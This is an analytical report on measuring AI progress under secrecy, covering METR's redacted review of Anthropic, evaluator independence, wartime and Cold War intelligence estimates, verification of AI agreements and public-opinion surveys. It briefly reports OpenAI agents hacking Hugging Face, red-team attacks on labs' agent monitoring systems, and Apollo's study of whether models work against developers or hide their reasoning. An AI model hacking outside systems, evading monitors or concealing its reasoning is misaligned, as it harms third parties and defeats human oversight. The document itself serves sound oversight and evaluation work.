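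Revenue was no better a guide. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. METR avoided this problem by studying one company, but that means its result can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up too.

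### The models nobody outside could test

The scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic gave METR data on three of them under code names. It finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

These models mattered because the public record in the spring didn't clearly show that progress had sped up. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out later but scored lower, only one point above the line. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate hadn't changed.

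Testing later models can show whether Mythos was a single jump or part of a faster rate of progress. If it was a single jump, Anthropic's best model half a year later should still be about six points above the old trend line. If the rate has risen to 1.9 times what it was, the gap should have grown to about 12 points. Models from July to October are late enough to show the difference, but outsiders couldn't test them.

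A fair comparison that includes unreleased models has to date every model in the same way. Suppose an analyst dated old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, which typically comes two and a half months earlier. Fourteen and a half months of steady progress would then appear to have happened in twelve, and the rate would seem to have risen by a factor of 1.2.

How much anyone should have changed their mind in November depends on what they had already read. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so readers of the Haiku card learned very little from the number itself. They did learn that an organisation with no shares to sell had looked at the data and agreed. People who had relied on the trend in public models, or who had expected 1.15 to 1.3, had more reason to revise their views. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report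 but describes the investigators as her colleagues, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### Reading a conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic gave METR this access in exchange for the right to remove any non-public information from the public version of METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

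METR therefore included a table of key evidence that lists what it could and couldn't discuss. According to METR, the table and other explanations in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The AECI result includes a number and an interval, so other people can dispute it. But most of the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of data, compute or new ideas that could slow progress, is redacted. METR reports that it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but adds that its understanding changed several times during the assessment and that it isn't confident. That finding is best treated as a well-informed opinion that may change again.

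The opinion still has value, but when the evidence is redacted, the assessor's reliability limits how much readers can learn from it. Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has risen by at least half. She thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if this is true and 20% of the time if it is false, since METR might misread the data or Anthropic might have selected what METR saw. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her probability rises to 63%. If METR had published everything and other experts had looked for mistakes and found none, she might lower the 20% to 5%. The ratio would then be 16, and her probability would rise to 87%.

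A reader who trusts METR should start from its conclusion and use the published evidence to check that the conclusion is plausible, because the published evidence alone may be badly misleading. If METR saw six pieces of evidence for a large acceleration and four against, but five of the six contained trade secrets, the public would see one piece for and four against. METR's conclusion would still reflect all ten. The reader also shouldn't count the AECI result and METR's estimate of "about twice" as two pieces of evidence, because METR relied on the first to reach the second.

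Some redactions hardly matter. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who works there, listed what METR had taken out, which was details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of it affected METR's conclusions. The number of redactions can also be a poor guide to how much the public is missing, because a company that leaves evidence out from the start has nothing to redact. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. Readers learn more from a statement of whether the conclusions depended on withheld material, and in November METR said that they did.

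Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought a redacted report was better than none. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. McCandlish's reasons are much weaker against a subpoena than against publication, since a few officials could read the report in confidence without giving competitors a guide.

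ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis can't replace the missing evidence if Anthropic applies the same rule about secrets to it. It can still be useful on Cotra's point, because Anthropic would have to agree that it has crossed the threshold or explain why she is wrong.

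### Who controls what evaluators publish

METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to non-public systems, data and staff. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, he said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

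The companies were less generous when negotiating the details. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

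Both proposals would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the evaluation. Employees may be less frank when a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two companies would make the companies harder to compare and leave each evaluator more dependent on the one that let it in.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Its first embedded evaluator, an AI business called Faculty that is owned by the consulting company Accenture, is one of these new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

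Even control over "what to publish" leaves room for disagreement, as METR's report had shown by November. METR chose its own conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them. Contract wording cannot fully separate the information a company most wants to protect from the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of earlier evaluations told Reuters that the two can be the same.

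The White House accord that AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures, but doesn't specify how to carry it out. Developers therefore choose their own evaluators and write most of the terms.

Money is the easier part of independence to fix. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it free access to models and the tokens to run them. In August, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That much funding lets it displease a developer without putting its finances at risk.

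But METR can't get access anywhere else. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access involves a trade-off. In August, after investigating how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they edited their report. They deserve credit for admitting it, and readers should assume that other evaluators feel the same pressure. An evaluator that worries about losing access will tend to soften bad news, so harsh findings deserve somewhat more trust than reassuring ones.

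This kind of pressure hasn't prevented unwelcome findings. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and had also found new weaknesses. Accepting these findings takes less trust than accepting an estimate of acceleration, because the company can test the attacks itself.

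### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It offered them access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, but pointed out that Altman had promised access equal to an employee's. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

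Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published its terms in most detail. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 11 weeks | Four months, with a team of six |
| Access | Internal scores, figures on training and compute, surveys; a few requests refused | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
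| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Staff testimony | About 15 interviews within an agreed scope, reported in summary | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

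Apollo's redaction clause is better than METR's on paper, but it would be hard to enforce. The clause lets OpenAI ask for the removal of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and a company can nearly always find something confidential in the evidence for an unfavourable finding.

The rule on staff testimony could matter more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system. Apollo can't publish that on her word alone. It has to find a record of the warning or get OpenAI to attest that her account is true. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it lets the company block publication of any problem that nobody wrote down. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how that limits its conclusions. If Apollo says what the testimony was about, readers should take the refusal seriously, although OpenAI might have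 refused because the statement was wrong or would reveal a secret.

Apollo plans to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developer, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The first three claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be weak evidence of good behaviour. When Apollo publishes its two reports, readers should first check how well they support the fourth claim.

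METR's new work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample saved versions of the model and the monitoring records. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. This could show whether they missed any in this run, but finding none wouldn't show that the same is true of OpenAI's other runs.

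Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers study what happens inside a model as it works, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use the findings to make models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which gives Goodfire an unusual reason to please its client.

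These arrangements differ so much that calling each one an "independent evaluation" tells the public very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes to fix this with four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's assessment of Anthropic and Apollo's assessment of OpenAI involved access that no outsider had a few years earlier. They still belong towards the lower end of the scale, because both have an end date and both assessors depend on the company to hand over the right records.

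## What do past estimates of rival states' hidden programmes teach?

METR could interview Anthropic's staff and read internal figures because Anthropic agreed to it. A government that wants to know how advanced a rival state's AI programme is can rarely expect the rival to agree. Intelligence agencies faced the same problem when they estimated rivals' tanks, missiles and biological weapons, and records that came out later show how accurate those estimates were.

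### Counting German tanks

Early in the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German arms production from prewar data and reports from spies and prisoners. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) recall in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* that an analyst could find a report to support any output figure for any factory, so he ended up choosing the figure that seemed reasonable to him. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment instead.

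Suppose an army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total $N$, and its enemy captures $k$ of them at random. The highest captured number, $m$, is probably somewhat below $N$. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) gives a short argument for how much to add. The captured numbers divide the range from 1 to $m$ into $k$ gaps, which together contain the $m-k$ numbers that nobody has seen. If the gap above $m$ is as long as the average gap below it, the total is

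$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m-k}{k} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, reach the same formula by counting possible samples. If the highest number is $m$, the other $k-1$ numbers must come from the $m-1$ lower ones, so

$$P(\text{highest} = m) = \frac{\binom{m-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Multiplying each possible $m$ by its probability and adding the results gives an average highest number of $k(N+1)/(k+1)$. Setting this equal to the highest number observed and solving for $N$ gives the formula above.

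If the captured tanks have the numbers 12, 47, 83, 101 and 140, the estimate is 140 + 28 − 1, or 167, with a standard deviation of about 28. If analysts didn't know that the numbering started at 1, they would have to use the spread $s$ between the lowest and highest numbers, which is 128. Clark and colleagues' formula for that case, $s(1+2/(k-1))-1$, gives 191.

Analysts can rule out many possible totals with serial numbers from only five tanks. If the army had 280 tanks, there would be only a 3% chance that all five serial numbers were 140 or lower. If it had 1,000, the chance would be about one in 20,000.

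German tank manufacturers received blocks of 100 chassis numbers and often left the end of a block unused, so the simple formula would have given too high a total. The analysts noticed the gaps from the last two digits. Among the Mark II tanks in their sample, 42% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last. If manufacturers used every number in the first quarter, they used about 60% of all the numbers in their blocks. Captured tanks also weren't a random sample, as *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) points out, but the estimates still turned out well.

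The table compares monthly production estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry, which the Allies obtained after the war.

| Month | Actual production | Serial-number estimate | Error of that estimate | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 39% too high | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 10% too low | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 4% too low | 1,550 |

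The comparison is slightly unfair to conventional intelligence. The conventional figures come from a document dated 10 August 1942, while the serial-number analysts started work months later and could use equipment and papers captured in the meantime. But the Allies' figure for June 1940 was still eight times too high in August 1942, after two years in which they could have corrected it.

The analysts' most impressive estimate used just two Panther tanks. Each had 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that shaped it. For one tyre company, the highest number among about 20 tyres was 77, so the formula gives 80 moulds. The analysts learned from British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, and estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

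The same method failed when one of its assumptions was wrong. Analysts estimated from the serial numbers on components that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. It probably finished no more than 6,000, because it didn't have enough sheet metal to assemble the parts. Estimates of assault guns for 1942 were 71% too low, largely because field teams neglected to record the guns' markings. Separate estimates based on the guns themselves had given the right level, but nobody adopted them.

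### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. Two satellite launches followed that autumn, and American politicians began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, reports that a paper by the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. Another CIA history, *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, describes an earlier scare over bombers, which people later attributed to Soviet deception at a 1955 air display.

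The National Intelligence Estimate that American agencies jointly agreed in February 1960, reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, calls the judgement of Soviet goals its "critical feature". Analysts had no Soviet plan to read, so they worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need to deter an American attack or strike first, and considered how fast they could build them. They assumed one missile factory for the low end of their range and two for the high end.

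| Date | Joint estimate of launchers | Air Force estimate | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, yet the analysts had been careful. In August 1959 a panel of experts noticed that the Soviets had made only 15 test flights since the previous November, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that they weren't running a crash programme. But the tests continued, and the analysts took this as evidence that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. In fact the Soviets had decided to build only a few, because the missile's supercooled fuel couldn't stay in it for long and a smaller, more practical missile was on the way. Better data on factories wouldn't have revealed that decision.

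The analysts could have given more weight to what they didn't find. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that a large force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been visible. Others explained the lack of evidence by pointing out that U-2 spy planes hadn't photographed large parts of the country.

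A rough calculation shows how much that excuse could explain. Suppose the U-2s had covered a quarter of the places where launch sites might be, and that the sites were scattered at random. A force of 160 launchers in groups of eight would have occupied 20 sites. The planes would have had a 0.3% chance of missing all 20, compared with a 75% chance of missing a single site. Finding nothing would have been more than 200 times as probable with one site as with 20. An analyst who considered only those two possibilities and began 95% sure of the large force should have ended up less than 10% sure of it. The ratio would be smaller if the Soviets had deliberately built where the planes hadn't flown.

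The next estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force gave the highest numbers, and a larger Soviet threat would help to justify its bombers and missiles. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts for mid-1961 as 200 missiles from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and 50 from the Army and Navy. Averaging them wouldn't have helped much, because even the lowest was more than ten times the true number. Despite their different interests, the agencies had all assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first missile in large numbers.

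New evidence arrived within a year. A CORONA satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and later images showed launch sites. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told them the missile gap was a hoax. By September the joint estimate had fallen to 10–25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The estimate forecast 75–125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91.

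The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 Soviet launchers in mid-1961. Its dissent, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gave four reasons, one of which was the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy". That is weak evidence, because a leader bluffing about his missiles would probably act aggressively too.

The agencies had not exaggerated everything. The September estimate hardly changed their figure for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe, because the new evidence supported it. They had been about right on one kind of missile while being badly wrong on another in the same country. An outsider who divided every official estimate by ten would have badly underestimated the threat to Europe.

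### A programme that stayed hidden

The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger than Western governments thought. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then in 1974 created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain and described an effort ten times as large as Western agencies had suspected. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed Pasechnik's account in 1992.

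Satellite photographs of Biopreparat's buildings didn't show what the buildings were for. The institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall, but a roof hides such tanks from satellites, and similar tanks can produce vaccines. A missile launcher, by contrast, stands in the open and has few innocent uses. The Soviets had also built germ-weapon production lines inside working civilian factories, so even a visitor would have had an innocent explanation for much of the equipment.

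In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and outsiders disagreed about the cause. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some independent scientists found plausible, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

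British and American inspectors also visited the civilian institutes in the early 1990s and concluded that they were part of an illegal weapons programme. By then they knew from Pasechnik's account where to look. His account corrected an estimate that was far too low, whereas Penkovsky had corrected one that was far too high. Both men had access and explained what the equipment was for, which photographs couldn't show.

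### Good forecasts in vague words

Famous cases can't show how accurate intelligence usually is, because people remember the great successes and failures. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts showed very good discrimination, giving clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

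Calibration was also good, and most of the remaining error was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might give a 75% probability to events that happen 90% of the time. Her average Brier score would be about 0.11, compared with 0.09 if she had forecast 90%. The analysts were more underconfident about harder questions and about those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that training makes underconfidence worse because it warns analysts only about overconfidence.

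Despite these results, the same analysts might have miscounted Soviet missiles. The Canadian forecasts mostly concerned politics in the Middle East and Africa, where analysts soon found out whether they were right and could learn from it. An analyst assessing a secret weapons programme may wait years to find out, and a single wrong assumption can spoil every estimate she makes in the meantime.

Readers can also misunderstand a good forecast, because most intelligence reports give probabilities in words. American and British agencies now define the words they use:

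| American term | Meaning | British term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

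Since 1951, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board that drafted the missile estimates, had wanted probability terms to have agreed definitions. That year an estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

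Publishing definitions only partly solves this. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines words such as "likely" with numerical ranges. Even volunteers who could see these definitions tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They did better when the sentences gave the numbers next to the words. If an underconfident analyst writes "likely" when she could have written "very likely", information may therefore be lost twice, first in her choice of word and again when her reader takes it as closer to 50% than she meant.

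Judgements expressed in words are also hard to combine. If a forecast is right only when two independent claims are both true, and each is "likely" on the American scale, the forecast has a 30% to 64% chance of being right. A reader who sees "likely" twice may not notice that the forecast could well be wrong.

### Which parts of an AI programme can outsiders count?

AI chips are the closest thing to tanks in AI development. A few companies make them in large numbers from components that outsiders can often count. Estimates of Huawei's chip output from its memory supply work much like the Panther estimate from tyre moulds. These estimates could also fail as the V-1 estimate did. If Huawei ran short of some other part, its memory would pile up unused and the estimate would be too high. Serial numbers might be less useful today, because a manufacturer could hide its output by printing random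 ones.

Estimates of what a state will do with its chips are closer to the missile estimates. An analyst may know that a country has enough chips for a very large training run but be wrong to believe that its leaders want one. They might prefer to use the chips to serve customers, or to wait for a better generation of hardware. She should keep three estimates separate: how many chips the country has, the largest run they could support, and the probability that anyone is carrying out such a run. American analysts also should not assume that Chinese leaders want what American companies want.

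Algorithms leave much less evidence. A better training method can fit in a few pages or in a researcher's memory. At the fourfold yearly improvement that SemiAnalysis cited, a secret one-year lead in algorithms would help a state as much as having four times as many chips.

A model's weights, the parameters that training produces, are almost as easy to hide. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on a single disk. A spy could copy them, and a state could move a finished model to another site without moving any chips.

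So a lack of evidence means different things for different parts of the programme. In the missile example, a large force had a 99.7% chance of being detected, so finding nothing was strong evidence against one. Suppose a secret advance in algorithms has only a 5% chance of leaving a sign that outsiders would notice. If they see no sign, they should multiply the odds of such an advance by 0.95, which barely changes them. Photographs of data centres can't show whether such an advance has happened, just as photographs of Biopreparat couldn't show whether it was developing weapons.

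The missile gap is also a reason to ask who gains from a high estimate. An American developer that wants lighter regulation, or an agency that wants a larger budget, benefits if people believe China is close behind. Its estimate could still be right, but there is more reason to trust it if someone with the opposite interest reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

### What states could verify

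States don't have to rely on spying if they agree to let each other check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that rival powers might agree because they could share an interest in avoiding a disaster, yet neither will hold back its own AI development unless it can trust the other to do the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet. They think that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace those tools.

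Inspectors inside a data centre could count its chips directly, which would remove most of the error in estimates based on cooling equipment. They would still need to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check the record.

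Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a state used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and a check always revealed it, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those used. Checking a chip is the harder part, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time an AI chip performs it, so a small mismatch could be harmless or a sign of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers ways to control this variation when models are in use, and ways to detect hidden backdoors in large numbers of chips.

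None of this would catch undeclared chips. Inspectors could compare the declared total with an estimate of production, but a small percentage error can hide a lot of computing. Suppose a state declares hardware equal to one million H100s and outsiders estimate that it has 1.2 million. The estimate could easily be off by that much, so the gap wouldn't prove that the state was hiding chips. Yet 200,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 23% utilisation could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, seven times the threshold in some American laws. An agreement with a limit that low would need records of each chip from the factory onwards.

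Algorithms are even harder to check, since inspectors can't count ideas and a state would be reluctant to show its best methods to a rival. An agreement could instead limit the computing power a state may use, and lower the limit as algorithms improve. The states would then have to estimate how fast algorithms were improving, including any that a state had kept secret.

People who work on a programme could report some of what inspections miss, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers how to protect whistleblowers from being silenced by their own state. Pasechnik had no such protection and had to leave his country to come forward, 15 years after Biopreparat began.

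## What do the public, policymakers and AI users believe now, and how accurate is it?

Most survey questions about AI are about whether it will be good for society, which nobody can check yet, or whether it worries people, and a worry isn't a factual error. So a gap between the public and experts doesn't by itself show that the public is mistaken. To find mistakes, researchers have to ask about the present, such as which systems exist, what they can do, or how fast their scores have risen. Those answers can be checked, just as historians could eventually check estimates of Soviet missiles against the launchers that existed.

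### A question with an answer

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) comes close to a factual test. In June 2026, the American polling organisation asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about level, and 33% weren't sure. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) listed the American option first for some people and the Chinese option first for others, so the order can't explain why more people chose China.

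The evidence at the time supported the 12%. CAISI, Epoch AI and UK AISI all put the leading Chinese models months behind the best American ones, and Huawei's chip output was a small fraction of Nvidia's. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted claims that America had lost its lead, came out less than three weeks after the survey.

Counting everyone else as wrong would still be too harsh. The third who weren't sure hadn't made a mistake. "Developing AI" could also mean building robots or releasing models that anyone can download, and Chinese companies make most of the best downloadable models. Some people probably also answered according to how they felt about the country, since 17% of Republicans but only 9% of Democrats chose the United States.

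In a poll by the British firm Public First, however, 51% of American respondents thought their own country was leading, 24% chose China and 25% didn't know, according to Futurism. Those figures add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for a tie, but that can't explain the whole difference from Pew's survey. If everyone who chose a tie in Pew's survey had picked the United States instead, its share would still have been only 30%. The rest of the difference must come from the wording, the timing or the choice of respondents, so a single poll is an unreliable guide even to what Americans believe.

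Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions about AI and automation in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants knew little but were widely pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Their pessimism could be justified, but it probably doesn't rest on much knowledge of the technology.

Asking people how much they have heard about AI is a poor substitute for testing what they know. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of Americans in February 2026 said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. People can hear a lot about a technology without learning how it works, and they tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do. Some don't know when they are using AI. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10%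 weren't sure whether they did.

### Where experts and the public disagree

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The table combines some of its results with later ones and shows what kind of claim each question is about.

| Question | Public | Experts | Kind of claim |
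|---|---|---|---|
| Is the US more advanced than China in AI? (June 2026) | 12% yes | Not asked | Fact, loosely worded |
| Will AI mean fewer jobs over 20 years? (2024) | 64% yes | 39% yes | Prediction |
| What share of US work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? | 10% | 18% | Prediction |
| Will AI have a positive effect on the US over 20 years? (2024) | 17% yes | 56% yes | Prediction and values |
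| Are you more concerned than excited about AI? (2024) | 51% yes | 15% yes | Feeling |
| Is AI advancing too quickly? (February 2026) | 63% yes | Not asked | Mostly values |

The expert figures are less reliable than they look. Pew Research Center emailed its survey to 7,933 people who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences, and about 13% completed it. In principle, the share of optimists on the full list could be anywhere from 7% to 94%, depending on the views of those who didn't complete it. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme. But Pew couldn't adjust the results for nonresponse because there is no census of AI experts to compare the sample with. It could weight the public's answers to match the American population, which matters because only 3% of the people it originally tried to recruit ended up in the public survey.

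Among the experts, men were also much more optimistic than women, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. The experts' overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would fall to about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. The list of conferences included trade shows, so some of these experts presumably sell AI products and have never worked on a frontier model.

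Pew finished surveying the public on 18 August 2024 and sent most of its expert invitations starting on 3 October, three weeks after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. The gap probably had little effect on views about the next 20 years, but it would matter for a question about what AI could already do.

People can also disagree about whether AI is good while agreeing about what will happen. In the Pew surveys, 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy. Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found similar median forecasts among academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5% a year. People who expect the same growth can still disagree about whether AI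 is good for the economy if they expect different people to benefit.

The public tends to expect slower progress in AI's capabilities than experts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises 68 forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from experts and the public. On questions about capability, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. But the public gave AI a higher chance than experts did of solving a major mathematical problem, and expected AI to use more electricity.

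People can expect slower AI progress than experts do and still say that AI is advancing too quickly. When they say this, they are comparing AI's pace with the pace they would like, so their answer doesn't show whether they know how fast AI is moving.

The AI Index's highlights contain a number that is almost certainly a misprint. They state that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The main text gives the experts' figure as 18% and the gap as 8.2 points. It also puts the 75th percentile of the experts' predictions at just over 30%, so the median can't be 80%. A legislative aide who copied the highlight into a briefing would report a gap of 70 points instead of about eight.

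### What the 2026 surveys add

Pew's 2026 surveys covered the public but not experts, so its most recent direct comparison of the two groups is from 2024. The newer surveys can show whether the public has changed its mind only where the question stayed the same. In 2024, 43% of Americans thought AI would harm them personally. In February 2026, 31% expected it to affect them negatively. These figures don't establish that opinion improved, because the newer question let people answer "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose.

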